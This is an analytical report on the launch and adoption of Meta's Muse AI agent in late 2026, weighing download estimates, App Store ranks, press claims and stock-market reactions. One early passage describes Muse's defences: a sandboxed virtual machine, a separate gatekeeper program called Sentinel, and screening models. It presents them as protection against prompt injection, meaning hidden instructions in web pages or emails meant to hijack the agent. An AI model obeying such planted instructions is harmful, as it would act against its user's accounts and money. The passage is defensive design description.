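# The adoption of Meta's Muse, September to early December 2026

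## What Muse is and how an app's popularity is measured

Muse is the personal AI agent of Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as filling in forms or buying goods, rather than only answering questions. Meta opened Muse to adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. By 18 September it was the top free iPhone app in Apple's US store (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). Over the following months the press measured its popularity in downloads, accounts, daily users and orders, and often treated one measure as if it were another. These measures differ a good deal, partly because much of Muse's activity takes place in Meta's cloud and people can use it without installing the app.

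*Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta's launch announcement, describes tasks ranging from sending an email or booking travel to open-ended goals such as selling a car for more or lowering a bill. Users message Muse as they would a person, in the app or in WhatsApp. For longer goals, Muse makes a plan and keeps working after the user closes the app, then contacts the user when something changes or when it needs permission. It stores details from earlier conversations and makes suggestions unprompted. In one of Meta's examples, it turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list. Muse runs on Muse Spark, a Meta AI model.

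### One purchase, from request to payment

A parent who wants a stroller, the item in a Meta screenshot that Kantra (2026) reproduced in *Meta wants you to trust Muse*, might type the request to Muse as a chat message. Muse then does the work on a virtual machine, a sealed-off portion of a server that behaves like a separate computer. Meta gives every user one, with its own web browser that the user can watch at work. The machine also has a file system and a terminal for running commands, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*, so Muse can build small tools for a job.

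Sheasha (2026), a vice president at Meta, described the layout of this machine in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*. Muse runs in an inner compartment, where full administrator rights don't extend to the rest of the machine. The security services and the more sensitive data are outside that compartment. Meta separated them from Muse because Muse has to read web pages and emails from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Meta assumed that Muse may already be under attack and designed the layout to limit the damage. Separate models also screen the main model's inputs and outputs.

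Muse can look for the stroller in two ways. It can browse ordinary shop pages, which is slow and breaks easily but works almost anywhere, or it can use the product catalogue of Shopify, a company that runs online shops for merchants. The catalogue is exact because it supplies prices and descriptions as structured data. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur, found both methods by inspecting the app's code and published his findings about three hours after the announcement, as PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (2026) reports.

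Any action Muse takes on the internet must first pass through Sentinel, a second program on the same machine that Muse cannot override. Sentinel allows a proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Users settle many of these cases in advance by choosing which accounts to connect and what Muse may do with them. For example, they can let Muse read email but not send it. A permission can also apply to a single transaction or expire after a set time. Passwords for connected accounts stay in secure storage, and Muse can use them but not read them.

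Muse does ordinary browsing without interruption, but it has to stop at the checkout because a purchase is hard to undo. The parent then sees a request with two choices, Allow or Deny. Meta's designers kept such requests few because they reasoned that a prompt at every step trains people to approve everything, PPC Land reported. Kantra doubted that users would read even the important ones closely.

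If the parent approves, Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link generates a single-use card, so the shop never receives the parent's real card details. Kaziukėnas found three checkout modes in the code. In browser mode, Muse types card details into the shop's form. The Shopify and Stripe Link modes instead exchange structured data with the shop's payment system. Meta described Shopify's payment service, Shop Pay, as "coming soon", so the Shopify mode may not have worked on the first day. A parent who declines all three modes can finish the purchase by hand on the shop's site.

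Link's purchase protections cover lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. It is unclear how much an American buyer could claim, because the help page PPC Land consulted gave its limits in pounds sterling. After the purchase, the user can check an activity log to see what Muse has done and what it plans to do next.

### Launch terms and the Muse names

At launch Muse was available only in the United States, and Meta gave no date for other countries. People could use it on iPhones, Android phones and the website muse.ai. They could also message it through WhatsApp (SiliconANGLE, *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse*, 2026). Meta promised support for its AI glasses.

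Basic use of Muse was free. Heavier users could pay $20 a month for the Power plan or $100 a month for the Maximum plan. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the free tier should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions would help with computing costs. Because people could easily try Muse for free, installing it is weaker evidence of commitment than paying for it.

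Muse carried no advertising, although Wang said Meta was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. Meta also promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. It could train its models on users' interactions unless they opted out. The company also promised to release Muse Confidential VM later in 2026, a version of the virtual machine encrypted with a key that only the user holds.

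Meta has used the name "Muse" for several products since the spring, which can be confusing. Muse Spark, which Fortune (2026) covered on its release in April, is an AI model, the system that an agent or a chatbot runs on. Muse Image followed in July. Meta released version 1.3 of Muse Spark on 2 September, in time for what Wang described as upcoming products such as personal agents, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta did not state which version powered the agent it launched six days later. Muse Wonder and Muse Ember are later models. Amplifying's *Muse Code* describes another product, a coding agent.

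Some launch coverage blurred these distinctions. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) called the agent "an agentic model powered by Muse Spark". Siegler (2026) distinguished the agent from its models in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, praising "the personal agent product, not the actual models that power it". From here on, "Muse" alone means the agent and its app.

The Meta AI app is another separate product, a chatbot with its own listing in the app stores. Meta created it in 2025 by renaming an existing app, Meta View, which already had 2.5 million downloads, according to Appfigures' *Meta Finally Joined the AI Race, Taking on ChatGPT and Grok*. By April 2026 people had installed it 60.5 million times worldwide, according to an Appfigures estimate reported by BusinessGhana (2026). These installs are separate from Muse's.

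### What each figure counts

Six measures recur in accounts of Muse's adoption.

| Measure | What it counts | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Chart rank | An app's position in one store's list for one country | Apple or Google |
| Download estimate | Installs from the app stores | Outside firms such as Sensor Tower and Appfigures |
| Account | A person who has set up Muse in the app, on the web or in WhatsApp | Meta |
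| Daily active users | People who use the product on a given day | Meta, or an outside firm's estimate |
| Retention | The share of new users who still use the app a stated number of days after installing it | Meta, or an outside firm's estimate |
| Agentic order | A completed purchase that a merchant's fraud or security provider attributes to an AI agent | The provider |

Chart rank is the easiest measure to check, since anyone with a phone can look it up, but it is probably also the easiest to misread. Apple's Top free chart mainly reflects recent downloads and does not show how many people have an app in total. Apptopia, one of several firms that try to reconstruct the stores' formulas, says activity by existing users also affects rank.

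The Meta AI app illustrated this in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark and updated the app on Wednesday 8 April. The app ranked No. 57 in the US App Store just before the release and No. 5 on Thursday, according to Appfigures data in BusinessGhana. Sensor Tower estimated that it had about 46,000 US downloads on iOS, Apple's mobile system, on Wednesday. That was 87% more than on Tuesday, which implies about 25,000 downloads that day. A climb of 52 places therefore accompanied about 21,000 extra downloads. Wednesday's US iOS downloads were less than a thousandth of the app's 60.5 million total installs. On Android, US downloads rose by only 3% that day. The 46,000 figure is only a rough guide to what fifth place required, because the app reached that rank on Thursday, when downloads may have been higher.

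A rank also does not show how far apart apps are. The top app may lead by a few hundred downloads or by several hundred thousand, and once an app is first, its rank cannot improve even if its downloads keep growing.

Neither Apple nor Google publishes download numbers, according to AppTweak, which sells estimates of them, so journalists rely on firms of this kind. The basic method is years old. As App Annie, an early firm in the business, explained to PocketGamer.biz, an analyst plots downloads against rank for apps with known figures, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate downloads for the other apps in the store. Appfigures uses a more elaborate version. It trains models on real figures shared with it for hundreds of thousands of apps, then applies the models to the data visible in the stores.

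Sensor Tower starts with data from a consumer panel and the app stores, then adds models and other companies' datasets. Panel members use apps that Sensor Tower publishes and agree to share data with identifying details removed, according to its *Responsibly Sourced Data*. In 2024 the company bought data.ai, formerly App Annie, and it says it has used both firms' panels and models since 2025. Its download counts exclude pre-installed apps, duplicate downloads and Android stores other than Google Play, as defined in a Sensor Tower gaming report (2025). Excluding duplicates should bring a count closer to the number of people who downloaded an app, though it still includes people who deleted the app the same day.

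A panel may not resemble the population at large, and the people who agree to share their data may adopt an AI agent sooner or later than others. A model trained on ordinary weeks may also misjudge a heavily publicised launch. Appfigures has made more than 100 major updates to its models to keep up with changes in the market, such as the lockdowns of 2020 and the AI boom of 2023. The company claims a very low error rate but acknowledges in *How to Compare Your Downloads and Revenue with Estimates in Competitor Intelligence* that its estimates fluctuate. Apptopia gives its margin of error as 20% for absolute values, so an estimate of 10 million downloads would be compatible with anything from 8 to 12 million.

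When a firm estimates an app's downloads partly from its chart rank, a high rank and a high download estimate are not independent evidence of popularity, so a news story that cites both has less support than it seems to.

Estimates of use deserve more caution than estimates of downloads. Discussing Sensor Tower's figures for Threads, Meta's text-based social network, Daring Fireball's *What's the Deal With Sensor Tower?* (2023) objected that the firm "can only estimate these numbers, it can't know them", because it had no access to Meta's own data. The same limit applies to estimates for Muse. Meta knows how many people open Muse each day, but it chooses which numbers to release and when.

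Muse's downloads and accounts are hard to compare because people can also use it on the web or through WhatsApp. Sensor Tower's early download count left those users out, according to InternetUA's *Застосунок Meta Muse посів друге місце в App Store США* (2026), a Ukrainian report that drew on TechCrunch. Even if the two totals were close, they could include partly different people, since some account holders use Muse only in WhatsApp and some people install the app but never set up an account.

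Cumulative downloads never fall. If 1,000 people install Muse on a Monday and 150 of them still use it 30 days later, its 30-day retention is 15%, but the download total is still 1,000. Daily active users would show the decline unless enough new users joined to offset it, so retention is a better measure of lasting use. Use is also harder to define for an agent. Muse can spend a day working on a goal while its owner never opens the app, and whether that owner counts as "active" depends on how the publisher of the figure defines the term.

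Agentic orders are the closest measure of Muse's intended use, at least in agentic commerce, which is shopping in which an AI agent searches, chooses or pays on the buyer's behalf. But an order can be counted as agentic only if somebody recognises the agent at the checkout. In browser mode, Muse fills in a shop's form much as a person would. Brent W Peterson, who writes on agentic commerce, said in a discussion reported by PPC Land that such an agent "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years". A provider that mistakes Muse for a human customer will not count the order as agentic, and a shop that takes it for a bot may block the purchase. The number of orders also does not show the number of buyers, since one household can place several.

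## From launch to first place in the App Store, 8 to 18 September

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented Muse on Tuesday 8 September 2026. In a recent 6,500-word manifesto, he had described an agent like Muse as a key next step for the company, according to Axios. The app was fourth in Apple's US App Store on Wednesday and second on Thursday. It passed ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to reach first place on Friday 18 September.

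The press gave conflicting accounts of these ten days. Some reports described a slow start, while Bloomberg cited an estimate that put Muse ahead of where the Meta AI app was in its first days in 2025. Differences in the platform, country and dates behind each figure explain much, but not all, of the conflict.

### Second place after two days

TechCrunch reported on 10 September that Muse had passed 83,000 US iOS downloads, according to Sensor Tower. Sunil (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*, repeated the figure a day later, along with Muse's ranks of No. 4 on 9 September and No. 2 on 10 September.

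The estimate of 83,000 downloads covers roughly two days, an average of about 41,500 a day, judging by a comparison in the TechCrunch report. ChatGPT's app had more than 500,000 US installs in under a week, or about 83,300 a day by TechCrunch's calculation. InternetUA reported that Muse took about twice as long to reach that number.

That was enough for a high rank. In April, the Meta AI app had climbed to No. 5, according to BusinessGhana, after a day with a similar number of US iOS downloads. Neither case shows how many downloads the app needed for first place, which depended on how many people were downloading ChatGPT.

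### Why first place took another eight days

Hall reported at 10:47 a.m. Pacific time on 18 September that Muse had displaced ChatGPT, so the change may have happened that morning or late the day before. *Meta's Muse becomes App Store's hottest download* (Revell, 2026) and *Meta's Muse AI Agent Surges To Top Of U.S. App Store* (dpa-AFX, 2026) also put Muse ahead of ChatGPT. Muse's exact ranks from 11 to 17 September are unclear. It may have stayed second all week, or slipped and recovered.

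Hall inferred from the chart that installs of Muse had picked up after its launch, whereas many apps get the most downloads on launch day, when publicity is at its height. Sensor Tower's estimates are consistent with this. The total rose from about 83,000 after two days to 902,000 after six, although the second figure, which Bloomberg cited, may include Android.

There are several plausible reasons for the delay, but none of the reports tested them. New users have more to set up than with most apps, because Muse is of little use until they connect email, shopping or other accounts. Some tasks, such as selling a car or lowering a bill, also take days, which would have delayed word of mouth because users had no results to tell their friends about at first.

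TechCrunch suggested that the timing of the launch had hurt the early numbers. A few days before, Meta had agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by several states over alleged harm to consumers from its social networks. Some people may have hesitated to give the company more personal data that week. If so, the effect would have been strongest in the first days and then faded, which fits the pattern of downloads. Several other explanations also fit, such as advertising that Meta may have added after the launch.

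Muse had an advantage in a chart of recent downloads. As Hall noted, OpenAI and Anthropic had added agent features to their existing apps, while Meta released a separate one. Someone who already had ChatGPT on their phone could try its agent features without downloading anything, but anyone who wanted the Muse app had to install it. First place is therefore weak evidence of which company's agent more people were using.

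Muse could have taken first place because its own downloads rose or because ChatGPT's fell. Apple had just released Siri AI, a new version of its assistant with its own chat app, in that autumn's system updates. This may have changed demand for either app, and the chart doesn't distinguish between such effects.

### What the Mac app could add

Meta released a Mac version of Muse on 17 September, one day before the app reached first place. People download the Mac version from the web, so those downloads don't count towards the App Store rank, as Hall pointed out. They are probably also missing from estimates of app-store downloads.

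The Mac version could still have helped indirectly. Its release gave the press a reason to write about Muse again, and people who installed it on a computer might have wanted it on their phones too. But it could explain at most the rise from second place to first, because Muse had been second a week earlier.

### A much lower rank on Android

According to Sunil, Muse was No. 338 in Google Play's Productivity category when it was second in Apple's chart of all free apps. A category rank isn't directly comparable with an overall one, but No. 338 was very low for an app that Meta had launched on both systems. No estimate of its Android downloads was available at that point.

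US downloads of the Meta AI app had similarly risen much more on iOS than on Android after Meta updated it in April. iOS users may have been more interested in these products. The difference between the stores' charts may also reflect their ranking formulas, since a chart that averages downloads over a longer period would place a new app lower at first.

It is unclear when Muse reached the top of Google Play. The reports by Hall, Revell and dpa-AFX cover only Apple's store, so they don't show that Muse was the most downloaded free app on American phones by 18 September.

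### Fitting the download figures together

On 15 September, The Information reported that Muse was getting 50,000 to 100,000 downloads a day. A week later, Sensor Tower's total since launch had passed 2.5 million downloads, according to Webrazzi's Turkish report *Meta'nın yapay zeka ajanı Muse, 2,5 milyon indirmeyi aşarak ABD App Store'da* (2026). The table compares these figures with those for Meta's earlier apps.

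| App | Downloads | Source | Platform | Country | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Over 83,000 | Sensor Tower, in TechCrunch | iOS | US | About two days from 8 September |
| Muse | 50,000 to 100,000 a day | The Information | Unclear | US | Reported on 15 September |
| Muse | 902,000 | Sensor Tower, in Bloomberg | Unclear | US | Six days |
| Muse | Over 2.5 million | Sensor Tower, in Webrazzi | Unclear | US | Launch to about 22 September |
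| Meta AI | 108,000 | Sunil | Unclear | US | "Debut" |
| Meta AI | 773,000 | Sensor Tower, in Bloomberg | Unclear | Probably many | Six days |
| Meta AI | 788,000 | Appfigures | iOS and Android | Many | First five days |
| Threads | Over 4.3 million | Sunil | Unclear | US | Launch day |

Muse was available only in the United States, so geography can't explain the differences among its download figures. The 83,000 figure covers about two days of downloads on iPhones. The 902,000 figure covers six days, which would have ended on Sunday 13 September if Sensor Tower counted from the launch, and may include Android as well. Both can be right if downloads rose quickly after the second day.

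The Information's range is harder to reconcile with Sensor Tower's estimate of 902,000 over six days, or about 150,000 a day. Even 100,000 a day would have produced only 600,000. Ordinary estimation error would not explain the gap, since a true total 20% below Sensor Tower's estimate would still be about 722,000.

The Information's range may cover iPhones alone. If half of the 902,000 downloads were on Android, the iPhone total would be 451,000. Subtracting the first 83,000 leaves an average of about 92,000 for each of the remaining four days, which is within the range. However, Android users would then have been downloading Muse as often as iPhone users in the same week that it ranked No. 338 in a single Google Play category. The range could also come from a firm with a different method, or cover different days. We cannot reconcile it with Bloomberg's figure for certain without knowing its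 platform and origin.

The later total of 2.5 million downloads supports the higher estimate, since 100,000 a day would have given Muse only about 1.4 million after two weeks. But that total also comes from Sensor Tower, so this comparison can test only whether the firm's figures are consistent, not whether they are accurate.

These totals also allow a rough estimate of the pace around 18 September. From the third day to the sixth, total downloads rose from 83,000 to 902,000, or about 205,000 a day, though the rate would be somewhat lower if the second figure includes Android downloads from the first two days. Over the next eight days, the total rose to 2.5 million, or about 200,000 a day. These estimates suggest that the big increase came in the first week and that Muse may have passed ChatGPT without a new surge, although an eight-day average could hide one.

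### Muse against Threads and the Meta AI app

The reports of a slow start relied on the first two days. Sunil wrote that Muse had not gained as much traction as Meta's earlier apps, and compared its 83,000 downloads with 108,000 for Meta AI and more than 4.3 million for Threads. The Muse figure was for iOS only. Sunil didn't give a platform for the other two, so they may include Android. The Threads figure also covered a single day, while the Muse figure covered about two and the Meta AI figure covered a "debut" of unstated length.

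If Meta AI's 108,000 downloads came in one day, Muse started more slowly on the available numbers. It averaged 41,500 iPhone downloads a day, less than half as many. Muse's Android downloads could have narrowed the gap, but given its rank on Google Play, they probably didn't close it.

After six days the order had reversed. Bloomberg's figures put Muse at 902,000 downloads and Meta AI at 773,000, a lead of about 17%. The lead among Americans was probably larger, because the Muse figure covers only the US, while the Meta AI figure seems to include other countries. Appfigures had estimated 788,000 downloads for Meta AI in its first five days, across both stores and in almost every country it tracked. Sensor Tower's 773,000 is so close to that estimate that it most likely has the same broad scope.

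Download counts also understate how many people could easily try the Meta AI app in its first week, because Meta had renamed an existing app and people who already had it could start using the chatbot without a new download. Nobody had Muse before its launch, so its phone users had to install the app unless they used WhatsApp or the web. Muse's 17% lead in downloads therefore isn't good evidence that it attracted more users.

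Meta AI's launch was also not an especially hard one to beat. Appfigures ranked the app's first five days in the middle of a group of five popular AI apps and considered this a fairly positive result for Meta.

Threads had almost five times as many US downloads on its launch day as Muse had in six days, and Muse had still not matched that launch-day figure two weeks after its own launch. The comparison is a little unfair to Muse, because Threads let people sign in with their existing Instagram accounts and find people they knew there. People also have a reason to join a social network at the same time as their friends, while an agent that books travel is just as useful to someone whose friends don't have it. Muse's first ten days were weak compared with Threads, but they were better than those of Meta's previous AI app once the count extended past the first two days.

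## Why the press and investors called Muse a hit in late September

By Tuesday 22 September, four days after Muse passed ChatGPT in Apple's App Store chart, much of the American press was treating it as a success. Revell called it the store's hottest download. *Meta’s Muse AI is exploding in popularity—and drawing heated backlash* (Herrera, 2026) also covered the opposition to it, notably from Amazon. Investors had reached a similar view the day before, when Meta's shares rose 11%. The public evidence was then mostly the chart rank and Sensor Tower's download estimates.

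### The CBS News article

CBS News published *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit as AI commerce starts to take off* that Tuesday evening. The article claimed that Muse was popular and that people were beginning to shop through AI.

To support the first claim, the reporter, Mary Cunningham, noted that Muse was first in the App Store and ChatGPT second. For the second, Cunningham cited people who study retail, including Neil Saunders, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, who said the buzz around Muse underscored the "acceleration of agentic shopping". Saunders expected more people to hand agents tedious jobs such as comparing deals across sites, but was more cautious than the headline. "I wouldn't say it's a tipping point," Saunders told CBS News, while calling Muse an important step for AI and consumers.

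The article also cited IBM, possibly for its survey with the National Retail Federation, an American trade group. In that survey, 45% of consumers said they turned to AI for help with shopping and 72% that they still visited stores, according to HomePage News' *IBM/NRF Study* (2026). A summary titled *IBM-NRF Study* reports that 41% used AI to research products, 33% to interpret reviews and 31% to look for deals. IBM's *Own the agentic commerce experience* adds that consumers' use of AI applications had grown 62% in two years.

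### How popular Muse was

On 21 September, CNBC reported Sensor Tower's estimate that Muse had passed 2.5 million downloads less than two weeks after its debut, according to Slashdot's *Meta's New 'Personal AI Agent' Muse Beats ChatGPT in Downloads* (2026). That is about one download for every hundred American adults.

The daily pace depends on when the newer count ended. Sensor Tower had put the total at 902,000 after six days. If the newer count ended around the weekend, after 11 days, Muse had averaged about 320,000 downloads a day since the sixth day. If it ran until CNBC published, the average was closer to 230,000. Both are higher than the 200,000 a day that a count ending on 22 September would give, so downloads may well have sped up around the time Muse took first place.

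Reuters reported a slightly later Sensor Tower estimate of 2.8 million downloads in two weeks, according to InternetUA's *Запуск Meta Muse розділив ринок акцій у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. It also gave an average daily growth in downloads of 55% over the first ten days. The figure makes more sense as growth in the running total, which would have risen from about 41,500 on the first day to about 2.1 million on the tenth. It can't be growth in each day's downloads, because that would have produced almost 6 million downloads in ten days. Percentage growth in a new app's running total always starts high and then falls, because 200,000 more downloads double a total of 200,000 but add only 8% to a total of 2.5 million.

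In the same report, Muse ranked above ChatGPT on both Google Play and Apple's store, in the United States and Canada. Within two weeks, then, Muse had climbed from its very low early rank on Android. Its presence in the Canadian charts suggests that Meta had released it there too, so the later totals may include some Canadian downloads.

Mullick (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse AI agent adds $192 billion to market value* that early downloads had surpassed ChatGPT's launch pace. TechCrunch had reported the opposite on 10 September. Both comparisons were reasonable when they appeared, because Muse started more slowly than ChatGPT's app but had overtaken its pace by the sixth day. The Muse figure may include Android downloads, whereas ChatGPT had no Android app at first. ChatGPT had also been available on the web for six months before its app came out, so its app downloads understate how quickly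 it gained users.

Better evidence that people were using Muse came a little later. Meta's internal data showed more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which described the launch as only weeks old. More than 4 million used it in some way. These numbers support the first half of the CBS headline better than the chart does, because they count people who used Muse in a given week. They don't show whether the same people were still using it a month later.

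### Whether AI shopping had taken off

The second half of the headline had much weaker support. Someone who installed Muse to sort email counts towards its chart rank as much as someone who installed it to buy shoes, so the rank can't show how many people were shopping with it.

The IBM survey also could not have shown an effect of Muse, because it took place about a year before Muse came out. IBM polled more than 18,000 people in 23 countries in the third quarter of 2025, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Brands, Retailers Navigating a New Reality as AI Shapes Consumer Decisions*. The survey does support Saunders's view that people want help comparing products. But asking a chatbot which stroller is best is very different from letting an agent pay for one, and in a January survey by Gartner (2026), at most 11% of US consumers would let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap household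 goods.

The evidence lacked a count of orders. *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Forter, a company that screens online purchases for fraud, began detecting Muse's orders only on 21 September. Forter therefore had at most two days of data on Muse when CBS News published its article. The phrase "starts to take off" was more a forecast about shopping than a finding, and Saunders's cautious wording was closer to what anyone knew at the time.

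### The share rise of 21 September

Meta's shares rose 11.43% on Monday 21 September to close at $741.25, on much heavier trading than usual (Dina, 2026, *Meta jumps 11% as investors bet on its Muse agent*). Mullick put the gain in Meta's market value at $192 billion. This fits a Forbes estimate that Zuckerberg, who owns roughly 13% of Meta, gained about $25 billion that day.

Meta's market value rose by about $77,000 for each of Muse's 2.5 million downloads. If every download had belonged to a person paying $20 a month for the Power plan, Meta would have earned $600 million a year. The rise in market value was about 320 times that. Investors were paying for the much larger business they thought Muse could become, or for what its success suggested about Meta's other AI work.

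Meta's spending helps explain why the press and investors were eager for good news. In April the company forecast 2026 capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion and reported its first fall in daily users, and its shares dropped 9% after hours. Investors had spent much of the year asking what this money would buy, and Muse was a Meta AI product whose downloads they could count.

Also that Monday morning, Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo, raised his price target for Meta's shares from $640 to $796, writing that the company "now has a story to tell" about AI. The old target was below Friday's closing price of about $665, so Gawrelski had gone from expecting a fall to expecting a rise of almost 20%. Some investors may have bought because of the new target, but it was itself partly a response to Muse, so its effect on the share price is hard to separate from that of Muse.

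Investors' enthusiasm also began before Monday's jump. Meta's shares rose 21% in the two weeks after Muse's launch, while the S&P 500 rose 1%, according to 金融界's *小摩：Muse有望成为ChatGPT后最广泛使用AI应用，重申Meta“增持”评级* (2026), a Chinese report on a JPMorgan note. Without Monday's jump, Meta's gain would have been about 9%. JPMorgan had upgraded the shares on 10 September, when Muse was still second in the chart and some reports described its launch as slow.

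### Why chip stocks rose too

*Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) attributed a surge in Intel, AMD and Arm shares on the same Monday to optimism about Muse. Two days later, InternetUA, summarizing Reuters, reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, had risen 7% since Muse's launch. Nvidia and AMD were among the leaders.

The likely reasoning is that an agent needs much more computing power than a chatbot, which uses it only while writing an answer. Muse may open dozens of web pages for one errand, and its AI model has to process each page and choose the next step. It can also keep working for hours after the user closes the app. This increases demand for the graphics processors that run AI models, a market Nvidia leads.

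Muse also needs central processors, which run each user's virtual machine. Intel and AMD make these processors and Arm designs them, so if everyone had an agent, these companies would benefit as well as Nvidia.

How much hardware this would take is uncertain. In *ChatGPT之后，下一个全民AI应用会是Meta Muse吗？*, 董 reported an estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion for 100 million users, or $300 to $500 each. At that rate, the 2.5 million people who might have downloaded Muse by 21 September would need about $1 billion of hardware, less than 1% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for the year. Muse had therefore hardly changed demand for chips so far. The case for chip stocks depended on Muse gaining many times more users, or on rivals building similar agents in response.

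### What the analysts forecast

JPMorgan said Muse could become the most widely used consumer AI app since ChatGPT. To do so, Muse would only have to pass the apps that came after ChatGPT, not ChatGPT itself. The published summaries of the forecast give no number of users or date by which to judge it.

The bank gave more substantial reasons. Its analyst, Doug Anmuth, pointed to early usage trends, the more than 2 billion people already on Meta's platforms and a generous free tier. Free users got 100 million tokens a week, according to 董. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, and the allowance sets how much work Muse will do before a user has to wait or pay. A large allowance makes Muse easier to try, but it also means fewer people have to subscribe.

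JPMorgan expected Meta to earn money from commerce later on. In its scenario, tens of millions of businesses would run agents that dealt directly with customers' agents, and Meta could charge a commission or a fee for each transaction. The bank set a price target of $820, about 11% above Monday's close, though it didn't expect subscriptions to rise more sharply until 2027. It thought investors would focus on adoption and engagement until then.

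Truist Securities, another investment firm, forecast that Muse could bring Meta at least $28.5 billion in additional annual revenue by fiscal 2030, InternetUA reported.

If all of that revenue came from the Power plan, which costs $240 a year, Meta would need about 119 million subscribers. It would need fewer if some customers chose the $100 plan or if it earned commissions on purchases, and more if customers cancelled or if it offered discounts or charged less in poorer countries.

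If we also assume that one user in twenty paid, Muse would need about 2.4 billion users in total. That is more than 800 times Sensor Tower's estimate of 2.8 million downloads and comparable to Meta's entire audience. Meta would at least have several years before Truist's date to open Muse in other countries and find out what people will pay for.

### Winners and losers on the stock market

Investors who expected Muse to succeed also had to consider which companies might lose business to it. On 23 September, Reuters reported on the expected winners and losers. The table combines Reuters' figures, as summarised by InternetUA, with other reports from the same days.

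| Shares | Change | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Almost +13% | Week to 23 September | InternetUA |
| Shopify, in the US | +11.4% | After it announced checkout through Muse | InternetUA |
| JPMorgan and Wells Fargo | More than −3% each | Week to 23 September | InternetUA |
| Charles Schwab | Almost −5% | Week to 23 September | InternetUA |
| Tripadvisor and Booking Holdings | More than −6% | Week to 23 September | InternetUA |
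| The New York Times | −10% | Week to 23 September | InternetUA |
| Planet Fitness | −17% | Week to 23 September | InternetUA |
| Expedia | −7.2% | Afternoon of 23 September | StockStory |

The winners were mostly companies that Muse needed. Shopify's payment service, which Meta had only promised at launch, was working with Muse within two weeks. PayPal said it would let people find and buy products through Muse.

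The losers seemed to have less in common. Investors feared that Muse would become a powerful price-comparison tool and weaken customers' loyalty to the companies they already used. StockStory's *Etsy, CarGurus, Cars.com, and EverQuote Shares Are Falling* (2026), citing CNBC's coverage, reported that traders at Goldman Sachs called what was at risk "consumer inertia". People keep subscriptions or return to the same travel site because checking the alternatives is tedious, and an agent can do the checking for them. Goldman's group of vulnerable stocks, which included Netflix, Expedia and Booking Holdings, fell more than 7% in six trading days.

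The same argument could explain why shares in Planet Fitness, a gym chain, fell, if investors thought Muse would cancel memberships that people had stopped using. It might also apply to banks and brokers whose customers leave money in low-interest accounts. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo published optimistic notes about Meta in a week when investors sold the two banks' shares.

Travel companies seemed the most exposed because booking trips was one of the tasks Meta had advertised. Moadel (2026), in *Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them*, linked the fall in travel booking stocks on 23 September to fears that Muse could book flights and rooms without these companies. According to StockStory's *Expedia (EXPE) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that travel, ride-hailing and delivery companies could together lose more than $5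 billion in revenue if agents took 5% to 10% of their business. StockStory rightly called this a scenario, not a result. Muse had 2.5 million downloads, so a $5 billion loss would have required $2,000 in lost revenue per download.

Falling share prices were also weak evidence that people were booking trips with Muse. Expedia's shares had moved by more than 5% on 21 occasions in the previous year, so a 7% fall was not very unusual. An agent that searches for hotels may still book through Expedia, which would then lose a visit to its site but keep the sale. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at the investment firm B. Riley Wealth, thought the fears of disruption were too far from reality.

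### Why a chart rank says little about revenue

The sceptical case was mainly about money. PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta's AI Woes?* (2026) acknowledged that Muse had succeeded in the App Store where Meta's earlier AI apps had not. But it pointed out that Muse costs more to run than a chatbot and that Meta expected most people to stay on the free tier. A free user who gives Muse many long tasks helps its reputation and perhaps its rank, but adds to Meta's computing bill.

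If Muse had 100 million users and 5% of them paid $240 a year, subscriptions would bring in $1.2 billion annually. The hardware in 董's report, spread over an assumed life of five years, would cost $6 billion to $10 billion a year before electricity and staff. Under these assumptions, subscriptions would cover no more than a fifth of the hardware cost. Costs per user may fall as chips and models improve, and people who rarely open Muse need little computing.

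Meta would then need another source of income, such as the commissions in JPMorgan's scenario. PYMNTS noted that few companies had tested such commissions and pointed to OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy and Shopify merchants without leaving ChatGPT. IBM had cited the feature as a sign of where shopping was going, but OpenAI had since closed it. PYMNTS concluded that shoppers won't necessarily buy inside an agent just because merchants have signed up.

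Unlike Instant Checkout, Muse can also use the websites of shops that have no agreement with Meta, which might help it. But those shops can block it, as Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, did on 21 September, the day Meta's shares rose 11%.

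## Whether people trusted Muse with their accounts and money

Amazon's block limited where Muse could shop. Muse also needed people to connect their email, calendars and payment details, and in the week of the launch there were good reasons to doubt that many would. On 11 September, Sataua (2026) argued in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that companies were more eager to automate shopping than consumers were to give it up.

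### Reasons to expect slow adoption

Sataua's main evidence was a survey by Vogue Business, a fashion-industry publication. Only 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and purchase history. Of those surveyed, 72% would not share their card details, 46% their browsing history, and 40% their location. Only 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries.

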